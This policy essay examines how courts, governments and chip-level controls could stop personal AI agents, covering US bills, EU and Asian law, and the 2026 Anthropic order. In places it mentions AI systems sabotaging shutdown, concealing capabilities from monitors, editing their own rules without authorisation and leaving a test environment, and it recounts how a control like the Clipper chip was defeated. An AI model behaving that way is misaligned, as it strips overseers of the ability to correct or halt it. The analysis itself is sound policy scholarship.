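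The Chip Security Act is now close to passing. On 3 December 2026, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding it and other chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Nvidia, acting by itself, will also require some cloud customers outside the United States to install software that can track its processors, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

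The version of the Act that its House sponsor offered in June would not create an off-switch. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would have the Commerce Department require a way to verify that exported chips have not been diverted, such as inspections, company attestations or location signals. It states that nothing in the section directs the department to require a kill switch. This wording does not prohibit one, and the final text may differ. The amendment also excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres, and all chips inside the United States, so it would not affect a home computer there.

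### Could a chip switch reach a home computer?

Control chips are already common in consumer products. CNAS (2024) gives the example of Apple's Secure Enclave, which ensures that iPhones and MacBooks run only legitimate firmware and operating systems. Some multiplayer games rely on a similar module in PCs to prevent cheating. CNAS intended its operating licences mainly for data centres, but thought limited mechanisms on consumer graphics cards might be useful if governments started to control exports of those too.

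If graphics cards did contain Petrie's blocks, a home operator would have little hope of removing them. But disabling the graphics card at home would not stop an agent that uses a hosted model, because the agent program needs only an ordinary processor. It would stop a model that runs at home, but also the household's games and video editing.

Petrie suggests, as future work, a more selective licence that might allow only particular models to run. This still wouldn't separate a harmful agent from a useful one, since the same model can write harassing emails and sort invoices. To stop one agent reliably, the computer would have to block any agent program that lacked an approved check, as a games console blocks unapproved software. Every owner would lose the freedom to choose what runs on their machine, in order to stop a few from misusing theirs. Even then, old computers without the control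 would keep working for years.

### The lesson of the Clipper chip

Opponents of mandatory kill switches often cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. It encrypted phone calls but left the government a way to listen, through a form of key escrow. Each chip had a unique key, which the government would divide between two of its own agencies, and investigators would need both halves to unlock a call.

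Each call began with a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the key to the call, encrypted with the chip's own key, and the receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless the field passed a check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that the check was too short. It had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random fields until one passed. The call would still be encrypted, but investigators would find no usable key in the field.

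Blaze's method let the phone's own user escape the escrow, but it didn't let an outsider listen to anyone's calls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* nevertheless describes the flaw as one that allowed unauthorised access through the government's back door. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece against a bill now before Congress, describes it in much the same way. Clipper is better evidence that people can defeat a control on a device they possess than that thieves will get hold of the key, so for a home agent it supports the worry that the operator will remove the check.

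*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by fifteen security specialists including Blaze, is a better source for the worry about thieves. They opposed proposals to guarantee governments access to encrypted data. They argued that such access would make systems more complex, and so more likely to contain flaws, and would conflict with the good practice of deleting keys after use. Whoever stored the keys would become a target, because one break-in could expose a great many people. They also asked which countries would get access, since a company that provides it to one government will find it hard to refuse others.

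*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) supports an international off-switch. It lists as an open question how to protect the switch from hackers, or from a misaligned AI that uses it to shut off other AI systems.

### Does a stop command expose anything?

CyberScoop's piece concedes that Clipper threatened confidentiality, because it gave access to private calls, whereas a kill switch threatens availability, because it can take a system offline. A supporter of escrow could go further and say that a stop command exposes no data, so a thief who steals the key can't use it to read the operator's mail. Unlike a leak of private messages, a pause can also be reversed, because the operator can restart the agent.

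This reply works for the command itself. If the agent program accepts one fixed message, checks the signatures and does nothing except pause, a thief can't use a stolen key to read files. But the code that receives the message could have a bug, and an attacker who exploited it could reach the operator's mail and passwords, because the agent program has access to them. Keeping the code small and separate from the rest of the agent would reduce this risk, as would having the program fetch orders itself so that nobody outside can connect to it.

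Under an expiring-permit design, the holder learns the home's internet address and when the agent is running. The holder could accept a limit on what it stores, like the one the court imposed in the Coreflood case. Petrie notes that even sending about 10 kilobytes of random numbers out of a chip may worry the owner of a secure data centre, because the same channel could carry other data.

Most of the exposure of private data would come from deciding whether to use the switch. To find out whether an agent is harassing someone, the switch's holders may ask to see its logs, which would include the operator's private mail. It would be safer for them to rely on what the complainant received and ask the operator only for the matching messages.

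Losing access to a system can itself cause serious harm. The police allegations about the former car dealership employee in Austin show how one person could use a stop command against customers who had done nothing wrong. Someone with a stolen agent key could demand money to leave agents running, or stop a campaigner's agent the day before a vote. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that shutting down chips in hospitals and essential services could endanger lives if the surrounding system has no fallback.

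Some of this damage is avoidable. Each installation can have its own set of keys, so that someone who steals one set can stop only that agent. A pause can expire after a few days unless the holders sign again. An operator who chose the scheme can leave it if the holders behave badly. A legal requirement to put the same switch in every agent would remove that choice and make the keys far more valuable to steal.

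## When can a court or government order an agent stopped?

A court can stop an agent even if it has no built-in switch. It can order the operator to turn the agent off, authorise police to seize the computer, or in some cases tell a company to close an account. These powers all predate AI. They are still the main ones available in the United States, because Perez found no AI-specific law there that lets an authority halt a running system. They work best when the victim can name the operator.

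### Ordering the operator to stop

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. To get one from a US federal court before trial, a person must show that they are likely to win, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the order serves the public interest. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a possibility of irreparable harm is not enough.

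In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or so, without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. An order issued without hearing the other side lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for up to 14 more.

State harassment laws are often more practical for a private person. In California, a court must rule on a request for a temporary order the same day or the next court day, and normally holds a hearing within three weeks. The judge can then grant an order lasting up to five years if there is clear and convincing evidence of harassment. The law covers email, but the conduct must serve no legitimate purpose and cause substantial emotional distress. The stranger who gets a daily enquiry about used cars probably couldn't show this, but someone receiving daily threats probably could.

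These orders bind the agent's operator, who has to receive the papers and can be fined or jailed for not complying. If the operator is anonymous, as MJ Rathbun's was, the victim can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court to make GitHub or an email provider hand over the account records. Following *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), many US courts first require the victim to try to notify the anonymous person and to show some evidence for the claim. This can take weeks or months, and the records may lead only to a false name.

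What an order stops also depends on its wording. A federal injunction must describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, so an order to stop emailing someone may not stop the agent from texting them. In a dispute Perez discusses, a court ordered Apple to let apps link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases and added a warning screen. The trial judge held Apple in contempt, and an appeals court agreed. In June 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating only the "spirit" of an injunction. Until it rules, a victim would be safer asking for an order against any contact, by any software, than for one that names email.

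A court could also order the operator to delete the agent, but it would struggle to check that the operator had done so. When the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete facial recognition models in 2021, it relied on the company's sworn statement. A ban on contact is easier to monitor, because the victim will notice if the messages resume.

### Taking the computer

Police normally need a warrant to seize a home computer. A judge must find probable cause that the computer contains evidence of a crime or was used to commit one. The federal stalking law requires that the operator intended to harass, intimidate or injure someone, so a merely careless operator would not be guilty of stalking. Once police have the evidence, a judge can approve a warrant within hours, and federal officers then have up to 14 days to carry it out.

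Removing the computer interrupts the household's other work and doesn't stop copies of the agent on other machines. Federal rules also let officers copy a computer's storage and leave the machine behind, in which case the agent could keep running. A victim therefore can't rely on a search to stop the agent.

Cutting off the electricity is less realistic. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system quickly, and that if private companies would not act voluntarily, the realistic option would be to go to court. The paper is about data centres, where on-site backup power kept the machines running in two recent grid disconnections. Few homes have backup power on that scale, but police with a warrant to enter a house can unplug the computer instead.

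### Ordering a company to act

An injunction binds the people in the lawsuit and anyone who knowingly helps them disobey it. A mail company that only carries an agent's messages is usually neither, so someone harmed by the agent would need a separate legal claim against the company.

In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act makes such claims difficult because it protects online services from liability as publishers of what their users post. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the California Supreme Court reversed an order requiring Yelp, which was not part of the lawsuit, to remove reviews that a lower court had found defamatory. The lead opinion relied on section 230. Shambaugh might have faced the same obstacle if he had won a defamation case over the agent's blog post. A host can still choose to remove the post after seeing the judgment.

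European courts have more room to issue orders to companies. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's highest court held that a search engine may have to remove links from the results for a person's name even if the linked page is lawful. Perez notes that one such order can limit access to material on many sites, though it leaves the search company to weigh privacy against the public's interest. Similarly, an order to a mail company would work regardless of which model the agent used.

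| Legal route | What someone must show | Usual time | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Immediate and irreparable harm, as well as a good case | Hours to days | The operator's conduct, if the operator obeys |
| California harassment order | Harassment that causes substantial distress | A day for a temporary order, about three weeks for a longer one | Contact with the victim, if the operator obeys |
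| Search warrant | Probable cause of a crime | Hours to days once police have evidence | Whatever runs on a computer the police take away |
| Order to a host or account provider | A legal claim or statute that covers the company | Days to months | One account or page |

Perez concludes that courts and agencies are best at stopping large harms that are already visible. They cope badly with small harms spread over many people, and with catastrophes that unfold faster than anyone can gather evidence. Most harm from personal agents is small and spread out in this way. Few people would go to court over one unwanted email a day, even if the same agent were sending it to fifty others.

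### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would give the US Department of Homeland Security shutdown power over AI systems. According to Perez, it is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. The bill is now before the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917.

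The bill applies only to large suppliers. An AI system qualifies if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company qualifies if it offers such a system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Anyone who runs or supplies the system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. The department would update these definitions every year.

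A person running OpenClaw, which is free, at home would be exempt and would fall far short of the revenue threshold anyway. The maker of an expensive open-weight model might be covered because it also sells access to the model, but it could stop only the copies on its own servers, so the bill could affect a home agent only by cutting off a hosted model. When the department updates the definitions, it must consider how companies release their models, so it might later cover more makers of open-weight models.

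Companies covered by the bill would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, and shut down the whole system. They would also have to be able to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department had identified as risky. The risk could be a breach of the law or of the company's terms. This suspension requirement is the most useful part of the bill for someone being harmed by a personal agent, because a suspension would not affect other customers.

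But the department could order a suspension only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
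- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only one of the bill's examples of a loss-of-control scenario requires any damage. The examples include a system that alters its operational rules without authorisation. Read literally, this could cover an agent that edits its own personality file without permission, as MJ Rathbun may have done. It probably would not cover an agent whose operator has told it to harass someone, because that agent is doing what its operator intended. The emergency power could therefore apply to a harmless malfunction but not to deliberate abuse. The bill requires any order to be proportionate, which should prevent a shutdown over something trivial.

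The definition also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Lieu and Moran presented the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill's definition of structured testing requires a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs.

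A company that receives an emergency order must carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its activity records, and try to notify the affected users. It has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The department has five days to decide, and if it doesn't answer, the request is treated as denied. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

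The bill gives none of these rights to the operator whose agent has stopped working. The operator would have to rely on the vendor to challenge the order, and even then could wait a week for the department's answer. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the system. Under the US Clean Air Act, by contrast, the regulator is expected to go to court in an emergency, but if there is no time, it can issue its own order for up to 60 days.

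After notice and a chance to be heard, a company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. It would face no penalty for suspending too many accounts, so a vendor in doubt would have a strong reason to cut off an operator who might be innocent.

In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If Congress does not pass it by early January, the bill will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will be well placed to do that because he joins the House Democratic leadership that month.

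### Stop powers in Europe and Asia

Of the forty laws, standards and policies in Perez's survey, only seven contain binding stop requirements. Three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The other four mostly stop a service or end someone's right to use it. A California law, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

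The survey leaves out measures against a single user because they keep the system running for everyone else. These measures may matter most for personal agents. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let a provider warn a user who breaks the law, limit the functions they can use, or suspend their service. A provider could use these powers against one abusive operator without disturbing anyone else's agent.

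The EU's AI Act leaves the stop button to private companies and users, and no public authority can press it directly. The maker of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must let the person overseeing the system interrupt it. A "deployer", meaning a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, must suspend use of a high-risk system and inform the supplier and the regulator if it has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed.

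Under the EU AI Act, national regulators can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous AI system, usually within 15 working days. The Act's definition of a recall includes "disabling the use" of a system, but it covers only systems supplied to deployers, and someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer. A regulator would therefore have trouble using a recall to disable a purely personal agent. This exclusion does not cover a freelancer whose agent sends invoices to clients, because that use is professional.

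The European Commission can also require the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The fine for refusing is up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such an order, like the American bill, would affect a home agent only through its hosted model.

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization comes closest to covering the operator directly. The head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request can go to a company that provides a service or to someone who develops or uses the technology, which on its face includes a person running an agent at home. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to.

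Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole government with no agency in charge. The science minister can recommend that developers build in a shutdown function but cannot require it. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds only that the minister can, after an investigation, order violations corrected. Neither law would help someone receiving unwanted email, unless the messages pointed to physical danger.

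China's 2026 measures on human-like interactive AI, which took effect in July, apply to providers of services such as AI companions. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. Regulators can order a provider to stop the service if it refuses to correct violations. The measures are unusual in also protecting the user's own ability to stop, because they require the provider to end the service promptly when a user asks to leave.

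Perez thinks Vietnam's law divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can require a suspension when necessary. By contrast, the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026 (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*).

### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

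The United States stopped two AI models in June 2026 without any law designed for the purpose. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only selected cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations could use it. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

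Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. The government published neither its order nor a specific finding, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

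Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department probably relied on export controls, which let it impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The legal basis for doing so was uncertain. A model's weights, the numbers that make it work, might count as controlled technology, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. Using American software over the internet has not traditionally counted as an export, which is why the House had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access.

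Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the method, and the government let access resume in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Any personal agent that used Fable 5 lost its model during that time, regardless of how it had behaved. The damage to operators was probably small, because the model had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. The same order against a model people had relied on for a year would have interrupted far more tasks. CEPA, a Washington think tank, criticises the lack of warning or a transition period and argues that the order hurt the people who defend computer systems.

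### Who should decide, and on what evidence?

Supporters of a government shutdown power can point to the same episode. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" and argues that a dedicated law would provide clear authority and process. The office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported requiring developers to keep a shutdown capability, a milder idea than letting the government use it.

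Two days before the order, Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of powerful models by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that the testers found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

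Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* is harsher, calling export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had. Days earlier, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models and disclaimed mandatory licensing.

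Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill says who would decide, but it is much vaguer about when, because its loss-of-control scenario could cover so much. By contrast, refineries and chemical plants have systems that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions, as Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) explain in *AI Kill Switches*. Engineers can define those conditions in advance as a pressure or a temperature, but nobody has an equally precise measure of whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

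A draft bill from Anthropic would set a much stricter test. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Politico published the draft in October 2026, after the company had been circulating it in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

Courts can issue restraining orders within a day, so a judge's review need not take long. Involving a judge would also have forced the Commerce Department to produce some evidence in June. But "imminent catastrophic risk" is a reasonable test only for taking a model away from everyone. A personal agent that harasses one person would never meet it. Suspending a single account should require less proof, because a mistake affects one operator instead of millions.

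Courts have objected to orders that stop too much. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. But the department then issued a second order with the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt, because the judge's injunction covered only the first order.

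Aviation has a better record of ending a stop. In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, before anyone had established the cause. In November 2020, it specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. Perez wants emergency orders against AI systems to work similarly. The authority would have to name the activity to stop, give its reasons, limit disruption to other users and specify what must change before the system could restart. Each order would expire soon unless the authority showed a continuing need. The people affected would get a prompt review, which would give operators the hearing that the House bill denies them.

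### Speech, property and the right to compute

In the US, the First Amendment also limits what a court or government can order. It makes it hard to forbid speech in advance, and an operator could often argue that an agent's emails and blog posts are the operator's own speech.

The First Amendment does not protect a right to keep writing to someone who has asked the sender to stop. In *Rowan v. Post Office* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders make a company stop sending them advertisements they found offensive. A narrow order to leave one person alone should therefore be fairly safe from a constitutional challenge. An order against publishing criticism is harder to justify. In *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), the California Supreme Court allowed an injunction against repeating particular statements, but only after a trial had found them defamatory. By that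 standard, Shambaugh could not have quickly obtained an order against the post about him.

A ban on using any agent would be even more doubtful. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, because it blocked so much lawful speech along with the dangerous kind. A person with a disability who uses an agent to read aloud or write for them would have an especially good argument against a total ban.

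Officials can't avoid these limits by pressuring a vendor. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a government official may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the official dislikes. A regulator therefore may not threaten a vendor into dropping a campaigner's agent, though the vendor may choose to drop it.

The Fourth Amendment matters most for a program on the operator's own computer. If police paused that program remotely, they would be interfering with the operator's property, so they would probably need a warrant except in an emergency. Ordering a vendor to stop serving the agent is less clearly a seizure of the operator's property. The Constitution also guarantees due process, which usually means notice and a hearing before the government takes someone's property. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed the hearing to come afterwards only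 in extraordinary situations. An agent sending threats might justify a later hearing, but an unpaid subscription would not.

Under Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, the government can restrict owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for conservative state legislators, has since adopted its own version, and legislators in Ohio have introduced a similar bill.

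The Montana law would do little to protect an operator who uses an agent to threaten people, because that is not a lawful purpose. A court order against one such agent should also be narrow enough to survive a challenge under the law. The law would make it hard for the state to require that every home agent include a way for the government to stop it, since most of the people affected would have done nothing wrong. It does not restrain vendors, which are private companies, or the federal government, whose laws override state laws.

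Montana's legislature could also repeal the Act or add an exception by passing another law. New Hampshire legislators have proposed putting a right to compute in the state constitution, where it would be much harder to remove. That would better protect operators from a hasty ban, but it would also make a mistake in the wording harder to correct if home agents proved more dangerous than expected.

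## How should the user's interests be weighed against harm to others?

A judge applying a right to compute would still have to weigh an operator's interest in an agent against the harm the agent does to others. Operators can cite their ownership of the computer, their privacy, their dependence on the agent or their attachment to it. Some philosophers would add that a heavily used device can become part of its user's mind.

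### Ownership and privacy

An operator who owns the computer an agent runs on has a strong claim to keep others from entering the house or running commands on the machine, but a much weaker claim over what the agent does elsewhere. Even Zhang and Xu, who want to protect people's right to use agents in their online accounts, define that right narrowly. The agent may do only what its user already has permission to do, and the right does not apply if the agent bypasses security or exposes other people's data outside its task. By the same reasoning, someone who may not send threats by hand may not send them through an agent either. Ownership is therefore mainly a reason to stop a harmful agent by blocking its mail account, where that is enough, instead of intervening on the operator's computer.

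Privacy also matters more to how an agent is investigated than to whether it is paused, because investigating it can expose the user's private information. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of a person they have arrested, partly because a phone holds far more private information than people used to carry. An agent's files can hold just as much, so police and vendors, like the holders of an escrowed switch, should start with the messages the complainant received.

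### Dependence

Losing a device can be much worse than losing the money it cost. The Argus II, an implant made by Second Sight, gave crude vision to people with a genetic form of blindness by stimulating the retina with 60 electrodes. Powell and Zhou (2026), in *Brain-computer interface commercialization*, report that only about 350 people received one. After years of financial trouble, Second Sight began phasing out the implant in 2019 and paused all technical support in 2020, which left some users blind again.

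According to an account carried by Science Friday, one user, Barbara Campbell, was changing trains in a New York subway station when she heard three beeps and her implant powered down. She lost the patches of light and dark she had relied on for four years. Nobody seems to have switched the implant off on purpose, but a deliberate shutdown would have had the same effect on her.

A patient whose neural implant stops working may return to a severe illness or lose an ability that the device had restored. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* calls such losses "deprivation harms". Some trial participants were willing to take out second mortgages to keep their implants, according to *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a review of research on removing them.

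A blind person who uses an agent to read letters and fill in benefit forms could suffer a similar loss. How serious it is depends on how quickly they can find a substitute. Someone with an unsupported implant can't simply switch to another manufacturer. An operator with a backup might have the agent running on another model the same day, though that would still be too late for a form due that morning.

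The bioethicist Joseph Fins has proposed a principle of non-abandonment for such patients. Under this principle, *The ethics of explantation* explains, researchers who implant a device in a trial would take on responsibility for the patient's continuing care and its cost. A vendor that sells a general-purpose agent for a monthly fee has made no such commitment, though one that markets its agent as a disability aid comes closer. Even a strong duty to the operator would not oblige the vendor to let the agent harm somebody else. If the blind person's agent were also sending threats, the vendor could block its outgoing messages and still let it read letters aloud.

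### Attachment

Feng and colleagues found that some operators treat an agent as a friend or partner, including people who wrote its schedule themselves and still felt that it made its own choices. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that users of the companion chatbot Replika expected to mourn losing it more than losing a favourite app, car or voice assistant. Of the losses they considered, they expected to mourn only a pet more. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed, which suggests that they were anticipating grief and not just annoyance at losing a product.

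Those were predictions, but users have reacted similarly to real losses. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports that when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users treated the change as their companion's death, even though the app still worked.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It compares what people wrote in related Reddit communities before and after 30 shutdowns and other disruptive changes to AI companions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thinking and grief rose immediately. The increases tended to be larger when a change removed more of what had sustained the relationship and, on several measures, when the company gave users less help with the transition.

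These results probably overstate the effect of a typical change. Do and colleagues counted a change only if users lost access completely or had a documented negative reaction to it. Reddit posts also show how a community is writing, not how many of its members became ill. But the pattern is consistent enough that anyone deciding whether to stop a companion should expect some distress.

Measures meant to protect people can also cause this distress. Character.AI, a companion service, barred users under 18 from open-ended chat in late 2025, following legal pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Some of those who lost access were highly distressed.

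An operator's distress at losing an agent counts whether or not the agent feels anything in return. That distress adds to the harm of stopping it, but the person being harassed has no duty to put up with threats because the operator is fond of the agent.

### Is the agent part of its operator's mind?

A more ambitious argument would treat disabling an agent as an attack on its operator. In *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, Carter and Palermos (2016) start from the premise that intentionally harming the parts of a person responsible for their mental faculties is assault. They add the hypothesis of extended cognition, which holds that a device such as a computer can be one of those parts if it is integrated closely enough with the person's thinking. If both premises are true, deliberately compromising such a device is plausibly a personal assault.

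Integration in this sense requires continuous two-way interaction. A shopping list doesn't qualify, because it influences the shopper without responding to them. Carter and Palermos compare two people whose laptops a hacker has ruined. One had just bought the laptop, while the other had spent two years arranging folders, shortcuts and settings around their habits of thought. Only the second person would be a victim of assault.

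One objection is that people can replace a laptop but not a brain. Carter and Palermos reply that a bionic limb might also be replaceable, yet destroying one would still seem worse than damaging property. They accept that a good backup largely removes the worry about today's hardware. The serious injury would then be an attack on the backup or the online account that holds it. This makes deleting an agent's memory far more serious than pausing the program. Carter and Palermos also point to people with dementia or brain damage who use their phones in place of memory.

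*Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition* (Ruiz Rivera, 2026) rejects the argument. One objection is that its account of extended cognition lets too much count as part of the mind. Another is that calling the damage "assault" either just relabels it or wrongly assumes that the moral right against assault always protects people more strongly than the right against property damage. *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law* (Capriati, 2026) raises a related worry about Palermos's later book, that extending these concepts could treat unlike things as alike.

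Ruiz Rivera's second objection seems right. If a person with dementia loses access to their memories, they are gravely harmed, however the law classifies the loss, and anyone deciding whether to stop the device can weigh that harm directly.

Some people experience a device as part of themselves. In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, a patient whose brain implant warned her of epileptic seizures says that "it became me". Another patient in the same trial reported the opposite experience, so implanting a device is not enough to produce that feeling.

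The argument also applies less well to agents that do more on their own. An operator who revises notes with an agent all day might meet the test of continuous interaction, but the operator of MJ Rathbun, who sent it messages a few words long and left it running for days, would not. An operator who did meet the test would also find it hard to disown what the agent had done, since the agent would be part of their own thinking. Even if the argument succeeded, it would not always rule out disabling a harmful agent, because the law sometimes allows force against a person to protect someone else.

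### What Mill's harm principle permits

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic argument that society may use power over a person against their will only "to prevent harm to others", and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason.

Under this principle, only harm to people other than the operator counts in favour of forcibly stopping an agent. Nobody may force a stop because the agent wastes its operator's money, deletes the operator's own mail or has become too important to them. When Summer Yue's agent was emptying her inbox, a friend would have been allowed to offer help, but not to overrule her if she had wanted the agent to continue.

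Mill thought that only some losses to others justify interference. Someone who wins a competitive examination harms the other candidates' interests, but society has no reason to prevent it unless the winner used fraud or force. An agent that books the last place in a gym class the moment booking opens is like the successful candidate. Andrew's agent did something different when it removed another person from a waiting list.

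The principle also covers the risk of harm. Mill wrote that a "definite risk of damage" to others takes an act outside the protected area of liberty, but he did not say how large the risk must be. In the case of poison, which people buy for useful purposes as well as for murder, he opposed a ban but would have let the state require sellers to record each buyer's name, address and purpose. For agents, the same reasoning favours rules that help victims trace an operator over rules that make everyone's agent hard to run.

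An operator may be innocent because an intruder has hijacked the agent, or because someone has mistakenly accused an agent that is harming nobody. Mill's principle permits stopping the hijacked agent, since the purpose is to prevent harm, not to punish the operator. Mistaken accusations are harder to deal with because the decision-maker doesn't know at the time that there is no harm to prevent.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that others may forbid a person with epilepsy to drive because of the risk, even though that person might never have an accident. He thought they should then compensate the driver for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis. An operator whose agent is disabled as a precaution has a similar claim to compensation.

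### A rule for uncertain cases

Suppose there is a probability *p* that an agent is harmful. Stopping a harmful agent would prevent harm *H* to other people, while stopping a harmless one would cost its operator *C*, measured in the same units. The expected harm prevented is *pH*, and the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − *p*)*C*. A stop is worthwhile on average when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

or, equivalently, when *H* is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times *C*. If the agent is as likely to be harmful as not, the harm only has to exceed the cost. If the probability is 10%, the harm must be more than nine times the cost, and if it is 1%, more than 99 times.

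For example, a company might monitor a million agents, of which 1,000 are harmful. If its detector catches 95% of the harmful agents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 950 harmful agents and 9,990 harmless ones. A flagged agent then has only an 8.7% chance of being harmful, because harmless agents are so much more common. Switching off every flagged agent is worthwhile only if *H* exceeds about 10.5 times *C*.

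If the operator loses a tenth as much from a pause as from switching the agent off, and the pause prevents the same harm, *H* has to be only about 1.05 times *C*. A pause usually prevents less harm, because a harmful agent may resume afterwards. If it prevented only a third as much, *H* would have to exceed about 3.2 times *C*, which is still much easier to meet than the condition for switching off.

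Checking the flagged agents helps as well. Suppose a human reviewer confirms 90% of the harmful agents and clears 90% of the harmless ones.

| Measure | Harmful agents affected | Harmless agents affected | *H* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off all agents, with no detector | 1,000 | 999,000 | 999 times *C* |
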